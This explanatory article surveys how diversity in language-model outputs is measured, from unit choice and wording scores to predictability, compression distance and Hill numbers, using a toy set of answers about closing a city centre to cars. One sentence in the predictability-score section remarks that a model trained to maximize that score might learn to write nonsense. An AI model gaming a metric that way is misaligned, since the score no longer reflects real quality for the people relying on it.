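# Measuring diversity in AI outputs when it is unclear what should count as a difference

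## What must be decided before diversity can be measured?

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by drawing one word or piece of a word at a time from those predictions. Because each draw involves chance, asking the same model the same question ten times usually produces ten different texts. How much those texts differ matters to people who use models to brainstorm, gather opinions or write training data for other models. Some researchers also worry that heavy use of a few similar models will narrow the range of what people write and think. Measuring the diversity of a group of outputs is hard because texts can differ in several respects at once, and whoever designs the score must choose which of them to count.

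In an invented example of the problem, someone asks a model "Should the city centre be closed to cars?" eight times and gets eight differently worded answers. Four support closure because it would clean the air, two support it because the streets would be safer, and two oppose it because shops would lose trade.

| What must differ | Number of kinds | How the eight answers divide | Share of the largest kind |
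|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 8 | one of each | 12.5% |
| Argument | 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 50% |
| Stance (the side taken) | 2 | 6, 2 | 75% |

All three counts are correct. Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide which outputs belong to the set, in what respect two outputs must differ to count as different (the unit of difference), whether differences are yes-or-no or a matter of degree, and how to combine the differences into one number.

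### Which outputs form the set

Answers pooled from several models can be more varied than the answers any one of them gives. Suppose one model wrote all four clean-air answers and a second model wrote the other four. The pool still contains three arguments, but a person who uses only the first model sees one. Similarly, if eight models each repeat a different answer, the pool is varied even though each model always gives the same answer.

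In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within a single model and between models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Average similarity within a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale, since answers to unrelated requests are bound to differ.

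Even within one pool, the choice of which answers to count can change the result. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. With those answers included, the pool had an effective number of 6.23 images for time, meaning that it scored the same as a pool of 6.23 equally common images. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

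Training also affects how diverse a model's outputs are. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further. In preference tuning, people or another model compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, a program tests each output, for example by comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result, and training makes outputs that pass more probable. In their plain forms, both methods reward good answers but not differences between them, so eight copies of a good answer score as well as eight different good ones. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gathers studies in which preference-tuned and similarly aligned models show less conceptual and linguistic diversity than their earlier, untuned versions. A diversity score for "a model" therefore means little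 until someone specifies the version, the prompt and the sampling settings.

### What counts as a difference

Which differences matter depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds and names the difference that matters for each. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but it can vary its answer and still be right when asked to name one Spanish-speaking country. If it is asked for the number of divisors of 196, it can usefully vary only the method, because the answer is fixed. For a riddle, the relevant differences are creative ones, and for advice or opinions, they are differences of view. Jain and colleagues use the term functional diversity for variation that a user would find meaningful for the task.

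That sorting helps, but it does not fully settle which unit to use. The question about cars is a request for an opinion, which suggests stance as the unit. But someone preparing for a debate might send the same question and care about the arguments, and someone who needs varied sentences to test a text classifier might send it and care only about wording.

No single ranking of texts by similarity works for every unit of comparison. Rios-Sialer gives the example of "Man bites dog", which is grammatically similar to "Dog bites man" but similar in meaning to a Spanish remark that someone is crazy.

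### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

In the toy set, an answer's stance is either yes or no, while wording can differ by degrees, since two answers may share all but one word. Arguments fall somewhere in between. Clean air and safety are different reasons, but they support the same side, and many people would call them closer to each other than either is to lost trade.

Researchers who want to measure how much two texts differ usually use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, placing it as a point in a space where nearby points are meant to represent similar texts. Embeddings are commonly compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For a yes-or-no answer, researchers can ask an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label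 or score outputs, a question such as "do these two answers give the same reason?"

Embeddings and LLM judges distort the measurement in different ways. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, point out that embeddings can pick up style along with meaning, and that their quality may vary between topics and dialects. Embeddings could place two clean-air answers, one chatty and one formal, further apart than their content warrants. An LLM judge can follow a definition of the unit more directly, but its labels depend on the wording of its instructions and on how well it applies them.

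*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the same set of outputs both ways. For the yes-or-no score, a classifier compares each output with all the earlier ones and groups those it classifies as equivalent; the score is the number of groups divided by the number of outputs. The graded score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. For the toy set, the yes-or-no score would be 3/8 = 0.375 if the classifier grouped by argument and 2/8 = 0.25 if it grouped by stance.

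Turning degrees of similarity into a yes or no requires a cut-off, and two answers can score above a plausible cut-off without sharing an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The pairs' median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72 because both answers responded to the same request in a similar register. Depending on how the team identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

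The time metaphors show how much the resulting descriptions can differ. Jiang and colleagues projected the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models onto a two-dimensional plot and saw two groups, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran one clustering method on the full embeddings of their own answers, for time and eleven other topics, and got between 22 and 41 clusters per topic; two other methods gave between 4 and 23. When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, the river appeared in 80.5% of answers, followed by a long tail of rarer images. Because their models were newer, they also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, and found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The labels give the most useful description for a claim about ideas, because their unit is the image itself rather than a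 region of embedding space.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Even if we count arguments and treat any two as either the same or different, the toy set's diversity score depends on the measure. Its eight answers contain 3 different arguments. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives 0.375, while the share of answer pairs with different arguments is 20 out of 28, or 0.71. If every answer is repeated once, the set still contains the same 3 arguments, but the ratio halves to 0.19 and the share of differing pairs falls to 0.67.

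Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, offers a way to sort such formulas. He compared uses of the word "diversity" in fields from ecology to energy policy and found that they all combine some of the same three properties:

- Variety is the number of kinds. The toy set has three arguments.
- Balance is how evenly the items spread over the kinds. The shares here are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a split of 3, 3 and 2 would be more even.
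- Disparity is how unlike the kinds are. If the two safety answers praised quieter streets instead, variety and balance would stay put, but the set would arguably be less diverse, because quiet streets and clean air are closer relatives.

These properties can move in opposite directions. Nguyen and Ploeger note that a larger dataset may contain more kinds without being any more even. If we draw eight more answers about cars, and seven are about clean air and one is about access for disabled residents, variety rises from three kinds to four, but the share about clean air also rises, from 50% to 69%. Whether the set has become more diverse depends on which property matters.

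They also depend on one another. Stirling stresses that counting kinds, or seeing how evenly items fill them, requires first judging which items are alike enough to belong together. In the toy set, a reader who treats clean air and safety as one argument about public health finds two arguments, split 6 to 2, while a reader who separates asthma from climate change might find four. A count of kinds therefore already includes a judgement about distance, even though it looks more objective than a distance does.

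To combine the three properties, Stirling proposes adding up the distances between all pairs of kinds, each weighted by how common the two kinds are:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of kinds i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair once. If the distance between clean air and safety is 0.5 and the other two distances are 1 (invented values, like the answers), then D = 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.25. If all three distances were 1, D would be 0.3125.

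A more general version raises the distance to a power α and the product of shares to a power β, so that a user can include or leave out either one. With both powers at 0, the formula counts the pairs of kinds, here 3. With α at 1 and β at 0, it adds up the distances, here 2.5. With α at 0 and β at 1, it is supposed to isolate balance, but it does so imperfectly, since three equally common kinds score 0.33 and eight score 0.44 even though both sets are perfectly even. Stirling doubts that any one index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, and he presents the formula as a tool for trying out different assumptions. The three properties have lasted better than the formula, and Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) have built a benchmark on them in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*.

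### What researchers measure, and why

Which choices make sense depends on what the measurement is for, and researchers often don't state this in their published work. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed 308 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, that appeared between January 2019 and July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. They discarded 39 as irrelevant, and 188 of the remaining 269 quantify diversity. In a large majority of those 188, the researchers endorse diversity without justifying it, so the survey team had to work out the reasons themselves.

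Researchers measure diversity for two main kinds of reasons, ethical and practical. The ethical reasons include treating different languages, cultures and opinions fairly, protecting users from toxic output or attacks, giving educational material broad coverage, and making tests broad enough to be trustworthy. The practical reasons are that users expect varied and informative text and that varied training data often improves performance. A few papers study diversity for its own sake, to understand it or to choose better measures.

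In the survey, 119 papers measure the diversity of something inside the texts, such as words, meanings or sentence structures. Another 51 measure the diversity of labels that texts carry, such as language, genre or the writer's politics, and 24 measure the diversity of the process around the texts, such as the annotators or the models combined in an ensemble. Estève and colleagues counted about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Simple counts of kinds appear in 78 papers, average distances in 52, and measures of balance alone in three. About half of the measures fit Stirling's three properties. Estève and colleagues keep those properties but don't use his formula, because later work found flaws in it. They selected papers by title, which could have missed relevant work, but a check of 100 more papers added little to their framework.

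Few studies measure balance, which fits poorly with the reasons researchers give for valuing diversity. In their survey, Estève and colleagues describe how researchers typically build a dataset to be inclusive and then report how many languages or genres it contains. But a collection with ninety languages can still be almost entirely English. The survey follows a principle from Sarkar's philosophical work on biodiversity and culture, that the reason for valuing diversity should determine the measure. In the toy case, a council that wants residents' opinions fairly reflected needs stance as the unit, a measure of balance, and some outside evidence of what residents think. A campaigner looking for arguments can ignore balance and just count the arguments.

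### Diversity relative to chosen structures

Rios-Sialer formalizes how measuring diversity depends on the purpose. The people with an interest in the outputs first name the features that matter to them, which he calls structures. Each structure has a scoring rule that gives any text a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A model's default for a prompt is its average score on each structure across its possible outputs. An output's deviance is its distance from that default, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference across structures.

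If "supports closure" is the only structure used for the toy set, the average score is 0.75. Each of the six supporting answers lies 0.25 from that average and each of the two opposing answers lies 0.75 from it, so the mean deviance is 0.375. If "gives a reason" is the only structure instead, every answer scores 1, so the mean deviance is 0 and the set has no diversity in that respect.

Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for short love stories about a nurse, and had three other language models judge the sex of the nurse and whether the couple was same-sex or different-sex. Over 201 stories, the average score for "female nurse" was 0.73 and for "male nurse" 0.02, and no story scored for a same-sex couple. When he fixed the opening as "At the altar, the nurse and her partner", mean deviance was 0.035, so the stories were nearly uniform on these features. When he changed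 "her" to "his", mean deviance was 0.622 and the same-sex score rose to 0.20. The same model can look almost uniform or quite varied depending on a single pronoun, which is a good reason to report diversity separately for each prompt.

The framework makes the value judgement explicit but does not settle it. Every structure on the list carries equal weight in the deviance score, so listing three near-synonyms for road safety would count it three times. Rios-Sialer concedes that the choice of structures is "always opinionated", and he leaves open who should make it. Omissions are harder to spot than duplicates. If the list leaves out whether an answer considers people who cannot walk far, the answers about the city centre could differ completely on that point without changing the score.

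## What do measures of wording capture?

Wording is the easiest kind of difference to measure because a program can compare words without anyone first listing the features that matter. The resulting scores are easy to compute and widely used, but they depend heavily on text length. Texts with a varied vocabulary can still repeat the same sentence patterns or ideas.

### Repeated words and phrases

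The most common of these scores is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Distinct-1 counts single words and distinct-2 counts pairs.

Suppose a model gives two short answers about closing the city centre to cars: "Cars foul the air" and "Shops need the trade". They contain eight words, seven of them different, so distinct-1 is 7/8 = 0.875. Now suppose it gives the same two reasons in longer answers: "Cars foul the air in the centre, and the children in the schools breathe it" and "Shops need the trade in the centre, and the customers in the villages come by car". These contain 31 words, 19 of them different, so distinct-1 falls to 0.61. The longer answers contain more information, but they score lower because they repeat common words, using "the" eight times and "in"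 four times.

Distinct-1 divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Every extra word raises the total, but only a new word raises the number of different words. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of length alone by drawing words from a fixed artificial distribution. Distinct-1 fell sharply as the texts grew longer, both in this test and on real film subtitles.

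Their remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words that chance would produce:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words in C random draws from a vocabulary in which every word is equally likely.

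| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total words (C) | 8 | 31 |
| Different words (N) | 7 | 19 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.875 | 0.613 |
| EAD with a vocabulary of 40 words | 0.954 | 0.873 |
| EAD with a vocabulary of 30,522 words | 0.875 | 0.613 |

The adjustment removes most of the gap if the vocabulary is only 40 words. It has no visible effect with the 30,522 words that Liu and colleagues used, because 31 random draws from so many words would hardly ever repeat one. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on collections of thousands of dialogue responses, where chance repeats are common. Researchers now also apply it to much smaller sets, such as the ten outputs per prompt in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). For ten answers of 200 words each, the formula would raise distinct-1 by about 3%. It would barely change distinct-2, because it then uses the square of the vocabulary size.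 Comparing ten short answers with ten long ones therefore still requires matching their lengths.

On the large collections, the adjustment helped somewhat. When crowdworkers rated the diversity of responses from ten dialogue systems, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between scores and ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 for everyday conversations, and from 0.62 to 0.65 for film subtitles. These figures are rough because there were only ten systems to rank. Liu and colleagues also found that the adjusted score still fell as text from Twitter got longer.

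Self-BLEU compares outputs with each other instead of pooling their words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the others as references and averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. Two answers that give the same reason in different words can score close to zero.

A third approach uses file compression. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. The compression ratio is the combined size of all the outputs divided by their size after compression, so more repetition gives a higher ratio. If ten answers take up 6,000 bytes and compress to 2,400, the ratio is 2.5.

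### Repeated sentence patterns

Two texts can share a sentence pattern while sharing almost no words. Researchers detect this by using software to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and then looking for repetition in the labels. They can compress the labels with gzip to calculate a part-of-speech compression ratio, or search for sequences of labels that recur.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call such a recurring sequence a template. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The team extracted the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length from each collection of texts and counted how many texts contained at least one.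 Among summaries of film reviews, about 95% of those written by models contained a six-word template, compared with 38% of those written by people. Changing the sampling settings of one model, OLMo-7B, had little effect on its share.

Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divided the number of templates by the number of words. Human summaries then had 0.040 templates per word and GPT-4o's had 0.041, which suggests that much of GPT-4o's apparent excess came from length. Llama-3-70B's summaries had 0.151, nearly four times the human rate, so they were more formulaic even after accounting for length. The type of text matters too. In summaries of medical evidence, where much of the phrasing is conventional, 83% of human texts and 88% of model texts contained a template.

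### Which scores overlap, and how length distorts them

Some of the many available scores duplicate each other. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) computed nine scores on news summaries by six models, using 500 articles from each of two collections. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the others, so it can stand in for several slower n-gram scores. It correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU and with a score based on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings of their words.

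Most of the scores also tracked length. On one collection, the correlation with the number of words was 0.87 for compression ratio and 0.90 for self-repetition, which counts how often four-word phrases from one output recur in others. The correlation was only 0.24 for Self-BLEU. Even the same journalists' writing looked less diverse in longer samples, with a compression ratio of 2.62 for full articles and 2.37 for their first three sentences.

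Differences in length can reverse a comparison between people and models. In the second collection, GPT-4's summaries were about three times as long as the human ones and had a higher compression ratio, 2.39 against 2.28. When Shaib and colleagues cut all the summaries of each article to the length of the shortest, GPT-4's compression ratio was slightly lower than the human one, 2.21 against 2.23, but its part-of-speech ratio was still higher, 5.43 against 5.31. Before the cut, Flan-T5's summaries were more repetitive than the human ones by both measures. They were not longer than the human ones, so length cannot explain that difference.

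Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting compression ratio, part-of-speech compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU together, always with the average length. Self-repetition and Self-BLEU add information because they correlate less with the compression scores, and the part-of-speech ratio separated human from model text best. The abstract of the 2024 version also lists BERTScore, but they advise against it in the body because it barely varied between sources. The published version leaves it out of the recommended set.

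Choosing scores with low correlation is a sensible way to avoid reporting the same thing four times, but it does not show that each score measures something useful. Self-BLEU ranged only from 0 to 0.047 in these summaries, and the team did not ask readers which sets seemed more varied. Self-BLEU is also slow because it compares every output with every other.

Cutting texts to equal length is a crude fix, because it discards any repetition near the end, and the scores change whenever someone adds a source with shorter texts. Length also matters when a diversity score serves as a training reward. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can shorten a model's stories, and uses a length penalty during training to keep the scores comparable.

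Another option is to make length part of the measure. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, work from the model's own probabilities and add up its uncertainty at every step until it stops writing. They prove that the total splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty about length + uncertainty about content once the length is fixed

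Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier studies reporting a loss of diversity after fine-tuning had overlooked changes in length. Their own results are mixed. Fine-tuning usually lowered uncertainty, but fine-tuned models tended to stay unpredictable per word in longer outputs, while base models, which have not been fine-tuned, often became more predictable. Fine-tuning also nearly tripled the correlation between uncertainty per word and variety of meaning. Total uncertainty still depends on length, because a longer answer has more steps to add up, so they also report averages per step.

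### Varied words with repetitive structure

Even when outputs are the same length, a vocabulary score shows little about structure or meaning. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) tested six families of models, mostly at around 7 billion parameters, on five tasks: continuing Wikipedia text, translating, summarizing news, continuing a dialogue and writing stories. They collected one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task, so their results measure variety across requests. A model could score well even if it answered any single request the same way every time.

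The vocabulary score was the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, each computed on a random sample of 40,000 n-grams to limit the effect of length. The syntax score was the average distance between trees of grammatical links, which a parser drew for each sentence. The meaning score was the average distance between sentence embeddings. Vocabulary scores correlated at 0.13 with syntax scores and at −0.14 with meaning scores, so they were a poor guide to either. Syntax and meaning scores correlated at 0.55.

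In story writing, the models were less diverse than people on all three measures. Nearly all of their sentence structures resembled ones that people use, but they covered only 35% (Llama) to 75% (Qwen) of the human range. In dialogue, the models were more diverse than the human texts in vocabulary and meaning, but the human dialogues came from scripts for English learners, an easy standard to beat.

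When writing stories, the instruction-tuned versions of the models, which are trained to follow requests, used more varied vocabulary than the base versions but less varied syntax and meaning. Measuring only vocabulary would have led to the conclusion that instruction tuning made the stories more diverse. Asking the models to be as creative as possible changed little. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, made vocabulary more varied but had no consistent effect on variety of meaning. Guo and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap between models and human writers may have changed since then.

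In other comparisons too, whether models write more or less diversely than people depends on whether words or grammatical constructions are compared. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), model texts scored 43.0 and human texts 38.5 on a measure of vocabulary diversity averaged over a moving window of words, even though the model texts were much longer. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports that human news text had more diverse grammatical constructions than the output of any model tested, though all except one of the models had more diverse words.

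### How predictable the next output is

All the measures so far begin with a list of things to compare, such as words, tags or trees. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) use a base model instead of such a list. The model takes several answers to one prompt as context and assigns a probability to the next answer. If the earlier answers make the next one much easier to predict, the set is repetitive.

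They express surprise in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, and divide by the length of the answer in bytes. For the k-th answer:

aₖ = −log₂ P(answer k | prompt and answers 1 to k − 1) / bytes in answer k

They average over many random orderings and take the last value, aₙ. Random characters would score very high, since nothing makes them predictable, so they multiply by a coherence term:

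D = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprisal per byte when the base model scores each answer separately, so C is close to 1 for highly predictable text and close to 0 for noise.

Khoriaty and colleagues first tried the score on artificial sets of ten texts, using two base models, the small GPT-2 and the larger Qwen2.5-3B:

| Set of texts | C (Qwen) | aₙ (Qwen) | D (Qwen) | D (GPT-2) |
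|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Several kinds of scrambled text | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The score is correctly lowest for noise and paraphrases. But mixing in incoherent texts produced the highest score under both models, which the researchers had not intended. Under Qwen, scrambled texts also scored higher than coherent ones. A model trained to maximize this score might learn to write some nonsense.

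They then tested it on sets of five answers that crowdworkers had written to be high or low in diversity. In its best result, the score sorted 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for a measure based on sentence embeddings, and it did worse than that measure on all nine tasks. They also scored ten answers per prompt from four training stages of OLMo-2-7B. On everyday instructions, the average score fell from 0.48 for the base version to 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.29 after preference tuning and 0.28 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This comparison required answers of the same length, so they shortened the answers and dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because the shortened answers were too short.

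This method leaves the choice of unit to the base model, so any pattern that helps the model predict counts as similarity, whether it is a phrase, a layout or an argument. Seven answers about the city centre could make an eighth more predictable because it gives the same reason or because it opens with the same words, and the score does not distinguish between the two. What counts as similar also varies between base models. Khoriaty and colleagues gave models one kind of text, such as a recipe, and then measured their surprise at another kind, such as a poem. The first text raised surprise by 4.9 bits on average for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and lowered it by 2.1 bits for one with 70 billion. The number of answers matters as well, because aₙ keeps falling as more answers are added. Scores are therefore comparable only when the base model and the number of answers stay the same.

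### Compression distance between models

Compression can also measure how differently two models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, wanted to know which models tend to make the same mistakes, since a second model is little use as a check if it shares the first one's errors. They start from normalized compression distance:

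NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

In this formula, C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is x followed by y. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the two together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If the texts shared nothing that the compressor could use, the two together would compress to about 900 bytes and the distance would be about 1.

This raw distance mostly fails because it also reflects length and the mix of characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which keeps length and character frequencies but destroys order, and computed the same distances on the shuffled text. Their score is the part of the raw distance that the shuffled distance does not predict. Without this correction, more distant pairs of models were slightly more likely to share wrong answers, although the measure is meant to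 identify pairs that are less likely to share them.

They calculated the score from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, then checked how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. After they controlled for accuracy and difference in meaning, more distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The average correlation was a modest −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when they measured meaning with better embeddings, although the effect persisted for a version of the score that removes each model's general tendencies.

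The effect was large enough to be useful. Tieman and Markou used their score to pick groups of five models that were as different as possible, then had each group vote on the answers. These groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. They also gave slightly more correct majority answers.

Tieman and Markou describe the measure as needing no model and no parameters, but it still depends on the compressor. Their main results use one that predicts each byte from those before it, and the association weakened when they switched to gzip or bzip2, which pick up less of the order within a text. The compressor determines which regularities can count as shared between two models, much as the base model does in the predictability score. Tieman and Markou can at least justify their choice by an outside result, the number of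 shared mistakes, whereas most of the wording measures have no such result to support them. That supports using the score to choose models that will check each other's answers, but the score would not help someone find out whether two models oppose closing the city centre for the same reason.

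## How does ecology count kinds that are unequal or alike?

Once a person or an LLM judge has sorted the answers about the city centre by the reason they give, the next step is to turn the result into a number. Ecologists have argued about how to do this for species since the mid-twentieth century. Their formulas use only the share of each kind and, in later versions, how similar the kinds are, so they work equally well for texts.

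### Diversity as average rarity

Half of the eight answers about the city centre mention clean air, a quarter mention safety and a quarter mention lost trade. An argument's rarity is 1 divided by its share, so clean air has a rarity of 2 and the other two arguments each have a rarity of 4. The mathematical book *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) defines the diversity of a community as the average rarity of its members. Four answers have a rarity of 2 and four have a rarity of 4, so the ordinary average is 3, which is also the number of arguments.

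Other kinds of average give more weight to the common arguments. The geometric mean of 2 and 4 is √8 = 2.83. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result, is 2.67. One formula covers all of these:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ)^(1−q))^(1/(1−q)) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of kind i, and the user chooses the order q, which can be any number 0 or greater. Rare kinds count for less as q increases. Order 0 gives the ordinary average and order 2 the harmonic mean. The formula divides by zero at order 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The expression in brackets is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Ecologists call this family of measures Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who introduced them in 1973.

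| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in the eight answers (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Stances in the eight answers (3/4, 1/4) | 2 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Arguments after eight more answers (11, 2, 2 and 1 of 16) | 4 | 2.59 | 1.97 | 1.45 |

Every Hill number is an effective number, so five equally common kinds score 5 at any order. Order 0 counts the kinds. Order 2 is 1 divided by the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are of the same kind. At infinite order, the Hill number depends only on the share of the most common kind.

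The last row of the table uses the earlier example in which eight more answers added one new argument but mostly repeated the point about clean air. The larger set is more diverse at order 0 but less diverse at orders 1 and above, and the ranking switches at about q = 0.74. Such reversals are common in real data. Using a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites off Norway, Leinster calculated that the order changes which site is more diverse in at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. He recommends plotting the score against q, in a graph ecologists call a diversity profile, so that nobody can pick the one order that suits their conclusion. A profile also shows when one kind dominates. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of great apes are human, so the profile starts at 8 and drops almost immediately to just above 1.

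Leinster also proves that Hill numbers are the only diversity measures based solely on each kind's share of the total that have certain natural properties. This rules out many other formulas but leaves open which order to use. Someone collecting arguments for a debate has reason to use order 0, while someone worried that a model keeps repeating itself has reason to use order 2 or higher.

### Why the score should double

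Suppose a model also gives eight answers about school uniforms, with three new arguments in the same proportions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The pooled set has six arguments, none shared between the two halves. Its Hill numbers at orders 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 5.66 and 5.33, exactly double those of either half. Shannon entropy rises only from 1.5 to 2.5 bits, and the share of differing pairs, again allowing an answer to be drawn twice, from 0.625 to 0.8125.

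Jost's article *Entropy and diversity*, which shares its title with Leinster's book, supports doubling with an example few people would dispute. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, yet their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost compares entropy to the radius of a sphere, which rises with the volume but would give dangerously wrong results if an engineer used it as the volume.

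His remedy, which works for any index, is to replace the index value with the number of equally common kinds that would produce it. With D equally common kinds, the share of differing pairs is 1 − 1/D. Setting this equal to 0.625 gives D = 2.67, the order-2 Hill number from the table.

Leinster adapts another of Jost's arguments to show how misleading raw entropy can be. In his example, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equally large islands. Each island has an effective number of 4 species and shares none with the others, so the total falls from 64 to 32. Entropy falls from log 64 to log 32, so the company can claim that 83% of the diversity will survive. But the 8 islands to be destroyed also have an entropy of log 32, so environmentalists can claim that 83% will be lost. The effective number falls by half, which is the sensible answer.

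The same problem affects comparisons between models. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared between them. Each community has half the species of the two combined, but 85% of the combined entropy and 99% of the combined index of differing pairs. Two models that share no arguments could therefore look almost identical by such measures.

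Effective numbers can cleanly separate diversity within models from diversity between them. Suppose one model wrote the four clean-air answers and another wrote the rest. The first has an entropy of 0 bits and the second has 1 bit. Their average is 0.5 bits, which converts to 2^0.5 = 1.41 effective arguments per model. The pooled answers have 2.83 effective arguments. Dividing 2.83 by 1.41 gives a diversity between models of 2, the highest possible value for two models, because they share no arguments. If eight models each repeated a different answer, diversity would be 1 within models and 8 between them.

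People can still use entropy to measure how hard it is to guess the next answer. The doubling requirement matters when people describe a change in diversity as a percentage or ratio.

### Allowing for similar kinds

Hill numbers don't account for similarity between kinds, so clean air and safety count as no more alike than clean air and lost trade. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold point out that six species of barnacle would therefore count as being as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their measure uses a table, Z, that gives the similarity of each pair of kinds, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

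They first calculate how ordinary each kind is, meaning its average similarity to a randomly chosen member of the set:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

If clean air and safety have a similarity of 0.5 and the other pairs have 0, the ordinariness of clean air is 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625. That of safety is 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.5, and that of lost trade stays at 0.25. Safety and lost trade are equally common, but safety is now twice as ordinary because it resembles the most common argument.

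The rest of the calculation follows the earlier one, with ordinariness replacing the share in the definition of rarity:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ · (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

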